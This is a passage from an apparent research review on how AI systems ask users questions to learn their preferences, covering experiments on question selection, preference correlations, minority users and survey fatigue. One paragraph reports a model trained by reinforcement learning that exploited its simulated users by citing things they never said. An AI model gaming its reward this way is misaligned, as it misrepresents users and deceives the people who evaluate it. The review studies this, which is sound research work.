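A language model can also supply the prior for an ordinary choice model. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B supplied priors for several sets of choices, including Swissmetro, a survey of travellers in Switzerland. Most of the other models tested predicted about as many choices correctly. The exception was the older Gemma-3-12B, which produced implausibly large monetary values. On two of the three data sets, its prior scored worse than an uninformed one on a measure that penalizes confident errors.

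### From guesses about the user to a question

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, carries out the whole adaptive loop with a language model. For a travel assistant it would work like this:

1. The language model writes a varied list of hypotheses about the user, such as "has little money and doesn't mind night buses" or "brings two small children and wants few changes".
2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the user's earlier answers would be if it were true. The method discards any hypothesis that gives one of those answers a probability below 20%, and treats the rest as equally likely.
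3. The model proposes some candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. For every combination of question and hypothesis, the model predicts the probability of each answer. The method uses these predictions to calculate each question's expected information gain.
5. The method asks the question with the highest gain, adds the answer to the record and returns to step 1. Hypotheses that fit the new answer stay on the list.

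Suppose five hypotheses remain, and the candidate question is "Would you take a night train?" The model predicts a yes with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10% under the five hypotheses, which gives an expected information gain of 0.42 bits.

The calculation doesn't need many hypotheses. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, it ranked five candidate questions in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85.

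The update in step 2 is cruder than Bayes' rule. If the user says yes to the night train, Bayes' rule gives the five hypotheses probabilities of 36%, 36%, 20%, 4% and 4%. BED-LLM drops the last two and gives the others a third each. This is simple and quick, but it has the same weakness as plain halving. If the user misread the question and one of the dropped hypotheses was true, BED-LLM will reject that hypothesis whenever the model proposes it again, because it checks each new hypothesis against all the earlier answers.

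### Which parts of the method matter?

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on the game of 20 Questions, using 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. One model asked the questions without seeing the list of targets, and a second model answered. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the target by the end of the game.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
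|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompted to reason before asking | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM with entropy alone | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |

Removing the check against earlier answers hurt performance the most. Without it, the method did worse on animals and things than a model prompted to ask questions directly. A language model's hypotheses aren't reliably consistent with earlier answers, even when the conversation is in its context. In one example, the answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but the 15 hypotheses from the smaller GPT-4o-mini still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

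The version that uses only entropy is uncertainty sampling, which doesn't account for unclear questions. For animals, the difference between success rates of 88% and 93% is small enough to be due to chance, probably because most questions about animals have clear answers. Questions about celebrities are often less clear, and the full calculation raised the success rate for celebrities from 64% to 86%.

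The last row shows that good candidate questions aren't enough. GPT-4o saw the same kind of candidates and judged for itself which was most informative. It did much worse than the calculation, even though the calculation used GPT-4o's own predictions.

Performance also depends on which predictions the method uses. BED-LLM has the model predict answers, given a hypothesis. A variant had it predict hypotheses, given an answer, and measured how much uncertainty remained over them. This variant succeeded in 70% of the animal games with GPT-4o. A model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are fairly meaningful, but its probability for one wording of a hypothesis is a poor guide to how likely the hypothesis is. The variant was also much slower, taking over 41 hours to play all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with about two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for a prompted model.

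All of these models are fairly old, and better reasoning may reduce the need for an explicit calculation. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured the information gain of questions in a city-guessing game. Open models with stronger reasoning asked more informative questions, especially early on. Information gain fell for all of them as fewer possible cities remained.

A model can also ask good questions and still guess wrong. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used 20 Questions and found that models whose questions were about equally informative could differ a lot in how often they found the target. When several models were given the same finished conversation, the stronger ones identified the target more often. So some of the failures come from how a model uses the answers, which fits the finding that GPT-4o's unchecked hypotheses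 hurt its performance.

### Five questions about films

Because a person's taste is less definite than an animal's properties, Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film preferences, using 200 simulated users. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a paragraph about each user's taste, based on a real person's ratings from the MovieLens data set. Another model then played the user and answered five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5.

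BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than a prompted model's, although the advantage was less striking than in 20 Questions. It was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. This is encouraging because real users will also answer in ways the questioner doesn't expect.

Entropy alone brought no improvement over prompting, probably because questions about taste are more often vague or irrelevant than questions about animals.

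The test probably makes the task look easier than it is. A simulated user with a one-paragraph profile has more coherent taste than most people, and the ratings reflect a language model's judgment of how well each film fits that profile.

### When asking makes the reply worse

Most assistants ask questions because they are prompted or trained to, without calculating information gain. The result can be worse than not asking.

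*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the newest. The models solved problems from ten existing benchmarks, ranging from competition maths to everyday social situations. Each problem had a correct answer, but the simulated users differed in how they wanted it explained. One might want plain language and reassurance, while another might want precise terminology.

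Each model replied under three conditions. In the first, it gave a generic reply. In the second, its instructions were to find out the user's preferences, with up to five questions, before replying. In the third, it saw the complete list of preferences. If $A$ is how well a reply fits the user, the score for asking is

$$100 \times \frac{A_{\text{after asking}} - A_{\text{generic}}}{A_{\text{full list}} - A_{\text{generic}}}$$

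For example, if the generic reply earns 3 points, the reply with the full list earns 4, and the reply after asking earns 3.2, the score is 20. A negative score means the user would have been better off with the generic reply.

The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, or 29%. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went badly may differ from 29%. Claude Opus 4 had a positive score on all ten benchmarks, while o3 scored −50 on a test of logic. The highest score was 40, so asking questions gave less than half the benefit of knowing the user's preferences in every combination.

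One reason is that the models asked, on average, fewer than 1.5 of the five questions they were allowed. Models that asked more tended to fit the user better. A user typically cared about only some of the 20 to 25 things a reply could adapt to, so one or two questions could easily miss them.

A model that learns little about the user should still be able to give the generic reply, but Li and colleagues suggest that models over-correct, changing parts of the reply that were already fine. For example, a user might say they are new to a subject, and the model might then drop the technical terms along with a worked derivation the user would have liked. Asking a question pushes the model to use the answer, even when the answer carries little information.

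Asking more questions doesn't always help. When the researchers forced models to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, replies to social problems improved with more questions, but replies to maths and science problems fitted the user less well.

Adapting to the user also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems when they gave generic replies, 61.8% when they were given the user's full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about those preferences. Two thirds of the drop therefore occurred even when the models didn't need to ask anything. A user who wants to avoid calculus, for instance, may need a different method, which the model may be worse at. Li and colleagues suspect that training on maths problems has tied models to a narrow set of approaches.

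These results depend on a language model's judgments of which preferences matter for each problem. Those judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the models' poor scores may therefore be due to users with implausible preferences.

### Newer models ask more, but not always better

Later models seem less reluctant to ask. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had five models advise simulated shoppers on clothes, films and books. The models could ask up to 20 questions over up to five turns, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically asked eight or nine. This isn't a direct comparison with PrefDisco, because the task was different and the models knew how many questions they could ask.

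No model uncovered more than 54% of a shopper's preferences on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the shopper to the right item 94% of the time when given the complete preferences, but only 28% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation.

GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already made clear. For example, one simulated user wanted a film with a strong adult female lead, and GPT-5.2 asked how strict that requirement was. Such a question has some value if the reply could change the search, but it uses a turn that could have revealed a new preference. GPT-5.2 also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns.

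In other cases, the user couldn't answer yet. A first-time hiker who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on a boot) has no preference about it until someone explains it. The simulated shoppers could judge some features only after seeing examples, and others only after an explanation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time when the shoppers could answer any question straight away, compared with 28% when they couldn't. None of the models explained technical features without being asked.

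Real people have the same difficulty. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and all of them asked for examples or an explanation of at least one feature. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation.

Models also misjudge how much information they still need. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models on logic puzzles with missing facts. The models almost always detected that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked out exactly the right facts more than 40% of the time, and giving them the number of missing facts helped only a little. These puzzles have definite solutions, so a model can in principle determine when it has enough information, but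 there may be no such point when it is learning a person's preferences.

None of these tests includes the models released in late 2026, so they may understate what the best assistants can now do.

### Training a model to ask

Another approach is to fine-tune the model. Choudhury and colleagues describe an early example, STaR-GATE (2024), as fine-tuning a model on its own successful conversations. A second model with access to the user's preferences generates a reply, and a conversation counts as successful if it makes the first model more likely to give that reply. TO-GATE (2025) added a penalty for ineffective questions.

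*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that starts with a complete profile of the user. The method generates questions that the profile answers, then removes those answers from the profile one by one. The model learns to reverse this process by asking for the missing information. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying questions are still rare in practice.

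More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many conversations and learns from how well they turn out. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) applied it to image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the hidden details it recovered. If the hidden details were a red car, a wet road and a cat on the left, a description that included two of them earned a reward of 0.67.

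For each request, the model held 32 separate conversations. Training made it more likely to produce text like that in the conversations with above-average rewards. Details that the model could guess without asking appeared in most of the conversations, so they hardly affected the comparison. But the reward didn't show which questions had helped, so a useless question in a successful conversation got as much credit as a good one.

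When it could ask one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before training. So the model had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better.

M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained model, against 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained model's final image was also closer to the photograph, and similarity improved nearly twice as much between the first request and the final image (0.016 against 0.0085, on a scale up to 1). Each round took about a minute and a half less.

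The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, however, and people's answers were longer too. Participants answered 43% fewer questions with the trained model but read and wrote 37% more words, so the number of questions alone doesn't measure how much they had to read and write. M R and colleagues think that participants stopped when they felt they had said enough, but some may have stopped early because long questions are tiring. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because participants didn't see the description that the model was building.

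When the trained model could decide when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. The number of questions had been fixed during training, so the model got no training in when to stop. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask the most important questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the model trained with patient users.

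A model may also learn to exploit its simulated users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning rarely adapted its questions to the answers, and that when the simulated users were talkative, it began to cite things they had never said. The model earned its reward because the simulated users did not object, as real users presumably would.

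Even a faithful simulated user can immediately answer any question about a photograph, and so could the participants, who could look at their photographs throughout. But someone planning a holiday may have to think before they know whether they prefer a quiet hotel or a central one, and this training does not prepare a model to help them do that.

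## How many questions can other people's answers save?

An assistant that has no information about a new user may still have a lot about its other users. If people who want one thing usually want another, the assistant can learn about both from a single answer.

Suppose a travel assistant has served 100 people and knows two things about each of them, namely which train they prefer and where they like to stay:

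| | Hotel by the station | Hotel elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Direct train | 40 | 10 |
| Cheaper train with a change | 10 | 40 |

A new user is equally likely to want a direct train or not, and equally likely to want the hotel by the station or not. The assistant asks only about the train, and the user wants the direct one. Of the 50 earlier users who wanted the direct train, 40 also wanted the hotel by the station, so the assistant can book that hotel and be right 80% of the time. With one question, it gets an average of 1.8 of the two preferences right, compared with 1.5 if the preferences were unrelated.

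Correlations also affect which question is best. Suppose the assistant must also choose a seat, and users split evenly between window and aisle, whatever their other preferences. On average, it gets two of the three preferences right if it asks about the seat and 2.3 if it asks about the train.

Other people's answers can help before the first question. If 90 of the 100 had wanted the direct train, the assistant could book it without asking and would usually be right. So a fair test of a method that uses correlations has to compare it with giving everyone what the average user wants.

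### Fifteen criteria and five questions

Bose and colleagues included that comparison when they tested their system, CAPE, on four kinds of problem from the PrefDisco benchmark. For each problem, CAPE considers 15 criteria for a good explanation, such as humour or formal definitions, but a simulated user typically cares about only two to four of them. It works in two stages:

1. Before it meets the user, CAPE fits a simple regression to the complete profiles of other simulated users. The regression predicts what someone wants on each criterion from what they want on the others.
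2. CAPE then asks the new user about five criteria, one at a time. After each answer, it updates its predictions for all 15 and chooses the next question, usually by expected information gain or a similar score. It passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

The table uses PrefDisco's scale, from 0 for a generic reply to 100 for one based on the user's full list of preferences.

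| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning by about 12 points, but more than half of that lead came from using the average user's preferences, which requires no questions. Asking five questions added about 5 points. The model trained by reinforcement learning also asked five questions, but it did worse than the average user's preferences on three of the four kinds of problem.

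Bose and colleagues also removed parts of CAPE to see which ones mattered. Without the correlations, the score stayed close to the population average even as the number of questions grew. This makes sense because five random questions cover only a third of the criteria, and typically just one of the three or so that a user cares about. With the correlations, five random questions closed 21% of the remaining gap and five adaptive ones closed 24%. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones, so choosing questions adaptively saved one question.

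On the social and common-sense problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. This gap mostly reflects CAPE's head start rather than its efficiency, because CAPE started from the population average, which was already well ahead of that model on both kinds of problem.

CAPE made more use of the answers than the model trained by reinforcement learning did. For example, when one user wanted a conversational tone and another strongly disliked it, CAPE then asked the first about humour and the second about formal definitions. The other model asked both users the same questions. It had 8 billion parameters to CAPE's 12,000 or so but did no better, which suggests that the structure of the preference data mattered more than the size of the model. However, these simulated users may have more orderly tastes than real people.

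### A rule for when to stop

VISTA, the system that Xu and colleagues tested on the World Values Survey, learned its correlations from the answers of 3,956 respondents in the United States and Britain. It summarises each person in 32 numbers, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each, and predicts their other answers from this summary.

VISTA stops automatically once no remaining question is expected to be more than a set fraction as informative as the best first question. If that first question scored 0.3 for expected informativeness and the fraction were 10%, for instance, VISTA would stop when no remaining question scored above 0.03. The researchers chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

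This rule ended the survey after about eight questions on average. Those questions provided 94% of the "gain", meaning the improvement in predictions from having a person's full set of answers instead of none. The first question provided 43.5% of the gain, and the first two together provided 70%. Asking ten questions instead of following the rule raised accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points, which could be chance.

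These percentages are shares of a small improvement in accuracy. VISTA kept 51 percentage points more of the gain than the best version of a standard adaptive test did, and this lead amounted to 1.65 points of accuracy. That implies a full gain of about 3 points. The first question would then add about 1.4 points, the second about 0.9, and the next six about 0.8 in total.

The results were weaker on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science, risk and their worldview. VISTA achieved 62.5% of the gain and stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions. The standard adaptive test achieved 58.3% with nearly ten questions. These results are not clearly different, and the standard test did better when only a few questions were allowed. VISTA was at a disadvantage because it had learned to summarise people from a different survey. There was also less to learn, since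 even a person's full set of answers improved predictions by only about 2 points.

### Reward models built from shared parts

A reward model for chatbot replies has no ready-made list of criteria or survey questions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used other people's comparisons to learn what such a list should contain. Their method, PReF, scores a reply as

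$$r = \lambda_1 \phi_1 + \lambda_2 \phi_2 + \dots + \lambda_J \phi_J$$

Each $\phi$ is a component that all users share and each $\lambda$ is the weight that one user gives it. The system learns the components once from many people's choices, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. The components were named only after the system had learned them, when GPT-4 labelled them. They included a scale from informal to formal and one from concise to elaborate.

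Suppose a user prefers a short, informal reply to a long, formal one. They may like brevity, informality or both. PReF searches for the comparison whose outcome is least certain given the weights that are still plausible. Here, a short, formal reply against a long, informal one would be a good choice. In the researchers' tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Learning a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as many answers.

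With simulated users, PReF's replies beat the starting model's 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Variational preference learning (VPL), a rival method that uses a neural network to infer a hidden profile from the answers, reached 78% after five answers but stayed at 80% from ten onwards.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's usual reply and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The components came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people at all. But the study didn't test whether volunteers preferred replies adapted to them over replies adapted to someone else, so some of the improvement could come from changes that most people would like.

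*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that learns a user's preferences without other users' answers. It generates a pool of replies to one request, represents each reply as a vector from a general-purpose language or image model, and asks the user to compare pairs of replies. To ask fewer questions, it treats every answer as correct and rules out all preferences that contradict it.

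In a study with 960 participants, people answered food questions according to their own tastes. They preferred UserAlign's choice from 20 replies to the model's default reply 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. With random comparisons, the figures were 73% and 77%. For a choice among 40 images, UserAlign's win rate was 80% after ten comparisons and 82% after twenty, hardly better than with random comparisons (78% and 79%).

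So a system can choose well for a single request without knowing anything about other people. But UserAlign starts again with each request, so a user who asked ten food questions would have to make 50 to 100 comparisons. PReF can reuse the weights it learned from the first 15 comparisons. The main advantage of the shared components is probably that they let answers about one topic carry over to another.

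### AI-written predictions in place of a survey

A new service has no earlier users, so several researchers have tried to get the correlations from a language model. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) started with 2,058 detailed profiles, each based on a real American. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each of these "personas" was to give each possible answer to 91 questions from the World Values Survey.

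The system then treats a new user as one of the personas and, after every answer, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is each one. It predicts the next answer by averaging the personas' predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

Wang and colleagues used this to predict real people's answers to five questions the system couldn't ask. The table shows the typical probability the system gave to a person's actual answer (the geometric mean, calculated from the published scores). Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess would score 25%.

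| Questions asked | Adaptive questions | Best fixed list found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.1% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 15 | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| 86 (all) | 36.9% | 36.9% |

Adaptive questions did slightly better than the fixed list when there were only five or ten, but the fixed list did better from 15 onwards. Its 20 questions even gave better predictions than all 86. With simulated users who matched the personas exactly, adaptive questions did better at every length short of the full set, so the likely problem is that real people don't match the personas. Adaptive questioning can settle on the wrong persona early and then use the remaining questions to refine that mistake. A fixed list is less affected because a misleading answer can't change the later questions.

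This prior also relied partly on survey data, because the researchers used the answers of over 70,000 people to set each persona's initial weight.

*Agentic-Priors* estimates how much real data a language model can replace. Across seven data sets of people's choices, the model's guesses about their trade-offs predicted probabilities as well as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people would. Judged by the share of choices predicted correctly, the guesses matched a survey of about six people at most, except in a study of beer. A survey of 25 people estimated the average trade-offs at least as well as the model did on all seven data sets.

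The language model's guesses didn't save many questions. On three of the data sets, their advantage in accuracy over starting with no information disappeared after the user made one choice. On three others, an advantage of 2 to 4 points remained after the last choice. Such guesses are therefore useful for the first few users of a new service, but the service should soon replace them with real data.

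### People who don't fit the pattern

In the hotel example, the assistant would book the wrong hotel for 20 of the 100 users, and it would be the same 20 people on every trip. With a stronger correlation, it would make this mistake for fewer people but would also have less reason to check. If the guess were right for 95% of users, asking about the hotel would provide only 0.29 bits on average. The assistant would probably ask about something else and never find out that its guess was wrong for the other 5%.

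*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) measured this problem in personalised reward models. On one data set, VPL correctly predicted 86.7% of choices for users with common preferences but only 50.3% for users with rare ones, which is about chance. On another, the figures were 77.2% and 30.9%, so the model usually predicted the opposite of what users with rare preferences wanted, presumably because it had learned the majority's preferences.

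To fix this, the researchers train a specialist model for each group, then train one model to imitate the right specialist for each user. On the first data set, this raised accuracy to 91.1% for common preferences and 75.0% for rare ones. However, simply giving rare preferences more weight during training achieved 90.1% and 73.3%, so most of the improvement doesn't require specialists. Both methods need enough examples of the rare preferences.

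The gap is sometimes smaller. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted users in PRISM, a data set of real people's preferences, into groups with similar tastes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the groups and was at least 65% for half of them. But a person with unusual tastes still has to go into one of these groups, and the group's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy for that person.

Some preferences may be missing from the model. PReF's predictions improved little beyond six components, which is a good reason to stop there if the aim is to serve the average user. But a component that matters to only 2% of people hardly affects average accuracy. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a recommender that simplifies preferences this way can give every majority user their favourite item while giving minority users popular items they dislike. More questions wouldn't help those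 users, because the model can't represent what they want.

The same can happen to whole populations. Wang and colleagues based all their personas on Americans, and they warn that a set of personas that underrepresents a group will assign low probabilities to that group's answers. Even when the personas include a group, a language model may predict stereotypical answers for it.

### Everyone is unusual about something

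Few people agree with the majority on everything. In Xu and colleagues' data from the World Values Survey, 27% of answers differed from the most common answer to the question. VISTA's personalisation is meant to improve predictions of these answers, but it can also worsen predictions of the majority answers, because someone with a few unusual opinions may still hold ordinary ones on most subjects.

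The researchers measured this by using VISTA's profiles to steer a language model's predictions. These profiles used all the available answers, so the results show what happens even without a limit on questions.

| Survey | Accuracy on minority views, after personalisation | Change on minority views | Change on majority views | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 40.7% | +6.4 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
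| PrimeX | 24.4% | +11.2 | −3.7 | +2.0 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the loss of 0.3 could be due to chance. On PrimeX, personalisation helped overall but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions where the user agreed with most people. On questions where the user held a minority view, accuracy was still only 24%. Every PrimeX question has two possible answers, so the model wrongly predicted the majority's answer about three times out of four.

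This matters more for convictions than for hotel preferences. The main pattern that VISTA learned from the World Values Survey links religious belief and traditional morality with opposition to immigration. A religious user who supports immigration may reasonably object if an assistant assumes they oppose it. VISTA predicted where people stood on this pattern from their other answers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual positions. That is high for a survey, but it accounts for only about half of the variation between people. The survey answers are also an imperfect guide to how people behave.

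### Noticing a bad fit

Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the patterns in the population, although VISTA doesn't do this yet. Suppose VISTA predicted four of a person's answers with 90% confidence each. If these predictions were independent, fewer than 1 in 200 people who fit the model would contradict three or more of them. Someone who did would probably need extra questions and a profile with lower confidence.

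VISTA's current stopping rule may miss such people, because when the model is confidently wrong about someone, it predicts very little information gain from more questions. Informative questions also tend to be ones whose answers the model can't predict confidently, so the answers rarely contradict its predictions. To detect a bad fit, the system would sometimes have to ask a question whose answer the model already predicts confidently. These questions would use part of every user's question budget, including that of the majority who fit well.

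*GUIDE* (2026) first finds out which considerations matter to the user, without using information about the population, and then adds the population's typical preferences. This prevents the average user's concerns from determining which topics come up, but it saves nothing on the first few questions, where the savings are likely to be largest.

An assistant can also use correlations for some decisions and not for others. If booking the wrong hotel would be a €10 inconvenience to the user, a guess that is 80% likely to be right has an expected loss of €2, which may not justify a question. But if the assistant guesses from a user's vegan meals and past train journeys that they refuse to fly on principle, and then hides all flights, a user who would happily have flown won't know there was anything to correct. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a reply relies on inferred preferences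 and letting them change those preferences. In this case, the assistant could mention that it has left out flights.

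## When do more questions stop helping?

People can give better answers with practice, because they work out what the features mean and which ones they care about. But fatigue and boredom can make later answers worse, and some people leave before the end.

Many bored people keep answering but put in less effort. In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick called this satisficing, or answering just well enough to get through. A person might pick the first acceptable option or give every item the same rating. Krosnick attributed satisficing to hard questions, limited ability and low motivation, according to *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025).

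Careless clicking makes answers more random, which a system can allow for, but a consistent shortcut is harder to detect. Someone who always picks the cheapest trip to save the effort of comparing options looks just like someone who cares a lot about money.

### Do people get tired of choosing?

*How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?* (Johnson and Orme, 1996) reanalysed 21 commercial surveys in which each person made 8 to 20 choices. Each respondent had a different set of questions, so the researchers could estimate average partworths from everyone's first answers alone, then from everyone's second answers, and so on. They measured reliability by splitting the respondents into random halves and correlating the two halves' partworths. In the eight surveys with at least 300 people and 10 questions, the squared correlation was 0.71 for the first question and 0.75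 for the tenth. Reliability also held up in the surveys with 20 questions, although people sped up from about 35 seconds for the first choice to 12 for the last.

Respondents' priorities did change. Brand mattered almost twice as much as price in the first question, but the two mattered equally by the tenth. Johnson and Orme think respondents became better shoppers. Satisficing could produce a similar pattern, because comparing prices is quick and people who all do it will agree with one another. But most of the shift had happened by the fourth question, which seems too early for fatigue. The early answers may still be the better guide to impulse purchases, while the later ones probably suit purchases that people think about.

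Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for fatigue in five transport surveys with 8 to 16 choices per person. The surveys randomised the order of the questions, so hard ones were not concentrated at the end. For each position in the series, the researchers estimated β, the reliability of people's choices. Reliability didn't fall consistently in any of the surveys, and in some it rose. In one group of travellers in Atlanta, it was 23% higher for the eighth choice than for the first.

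The first answer was sometimes the least useful. In their first choice, Danish travellers who weren't commuting picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no significant effect. This habit faded quickly, but an assistant that asks only one question would get the answer most affected by it.

These results contradict a much-cited 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people made more errors as they went through an average of 13 choices. That survey drew pairs from nine options and continued until the answers implied a complete ranking, so people saw the same options repeatedly. Hess and colleagues suggest that this repetition may have caused the fatigue. Some adaptive methods also repeat options. For example, Jamieson and Nowak's ranking algorithm compares each new hotel with ones the user has already seen.

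Other studies fall in between. Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011), in *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, gave 1,053 people 5, 9 or 17 choices about dental services. People with 17 choices answered somewhat less consistently than people with 5, but said they were no less certain of their answers. *How much is too much?* (2007) found that the number of choices had no significant effect on how much Swedish households would pay to reduce power cuts. In two of the studies that Hess and colleagues review, answers improved over the first six or nine choices and then got worse.

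*Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) found a decline in consistency only among people who answered online. Those who answered the same survey by post were consistent throughout, perhaps because they could fill it in when it suited them. But some of the surveys in *Not bored yet* were also online and showed no decline, so the medium can't be the whole explanation.

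Most people who agree to take a survey can handle 10 to 20 simple choices. Sawtooth Software's *Selecting the Number of Tasks* warns of poor data beyond about 30 choices. Simplifying the questions may help as much as asking fewer. A 2016 meta-analysis by Watson, Becker and de Bekker-Grob, quoted by Healthcare Economist, advises researchers who want to reduce respondents' mental effort to focus on the number of features in each choice.

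### People who leave

Answers to later questions can look better than they should if the most tired people have already left. *Dropouts on the Web* reports an average dropout rate of about 30% for web surveys that recruit through open advertisements and 15% for those that invite particular people. For interviews, the rate is usually below 5%.

Some people never start a survey if they expect it to be long. Hanson and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in Croatia by Galesic and Bosnjak, who told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Of those people, 75%, 65% and 62% respectively started it. Respondents gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to questions near the end. The uniformity is the clearest sign of satisficing. Faster answers aren't necessarily worse, since respondents in Johnson and Orme's surveys also sped up without becoming less reliable.

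The first few minutes of a survey seem to put off more people than later ones. In Galesic and Bosnjak's experiment, going from 10 to 20 minutes lowered participation by 10 percentage points, but going from 20 to 30 lowered it by only 3. Hanson and colleagues compared 35-minute and 50-minute versions of a survey in Austria. The shorter version had only a slightly higher response rate, and its data were not clearly better. Someone willing to answer for 35 minutes will probably also answer for 50, but these results are weak evidence about users who expected no questions at all.

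### What a tired answer is worth

Suppose fatigue raises a user's error rate from 5% to 15%. A question that splits the possibilities evenly then provides 0.39 bits instead of 0.71, so the assistant needs almost two answers from a tired user to learn as much as it would from one answer from a rested user. This example is pessimistic, because under the logit rule β would have to fall by about 41%, and Hess and colleagues found no consistent fall.

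An answer from a tired user still helps if the assistant allows for the extra errors. If the assistant keeps assuming a 5% error rate, it becomes overconfident, and the answer improves its predictions by only 0.29 bits instead of 0.39 (measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth). If it assumes 5% when the real error rate is above about 22%, asking makes its predictions worse on average.

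Adaptive questions also tend to get harder. Suppose an hour is worth €21 to a user, and the assistant starts with a range of €0 to €64 and keeps halving it. It tests €32, €16, €24 and then €20. If the trips differ by 5 hours and β is 0.05 per euro, the chances of a wrong answer are 6%, 22%, 32% and 44%. Errors become more likely even if the user isn't tired, because each threshold is closer to €21 than the last.

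Close choices probably also take more effort, so adaptive questions may tire people sooner than a questionnaire that mixes easy and hard ones. There is little direct evidence for this. In the heart transplant study, the people who gave up on the adaptive questions did so after about eight, but the subject was also difficult. DOSE's adaptive questions, however, took people less time than price lists.

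People also don't seem to avoid close choices when they can. The surveys that Johnson and Orme analysed let people answer "none". If people used this answer to avoid close choices, they would choose it more often when the second-best option was nearly as good as the best. In all seven surveys with a clear pattern, they chose it less often when the second-best option was better, so they seem to have used it to reject bad options.

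### How many questions will an assistant's user answer?

When M R and colleagues let people decide how many questions about an image to answer, people answered a median of three per round over 456 rounds. They answered one question or none in at least a quarter of the rounds, and five or fewer in at least three quarters. The participants were paid and expected a bonus for good results, so ordinary users may be less patient.

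The simulated "impatient" users in the same project were much more patient than this. The researchers set the probability that a user answers at most $b$ of $B$ questions to

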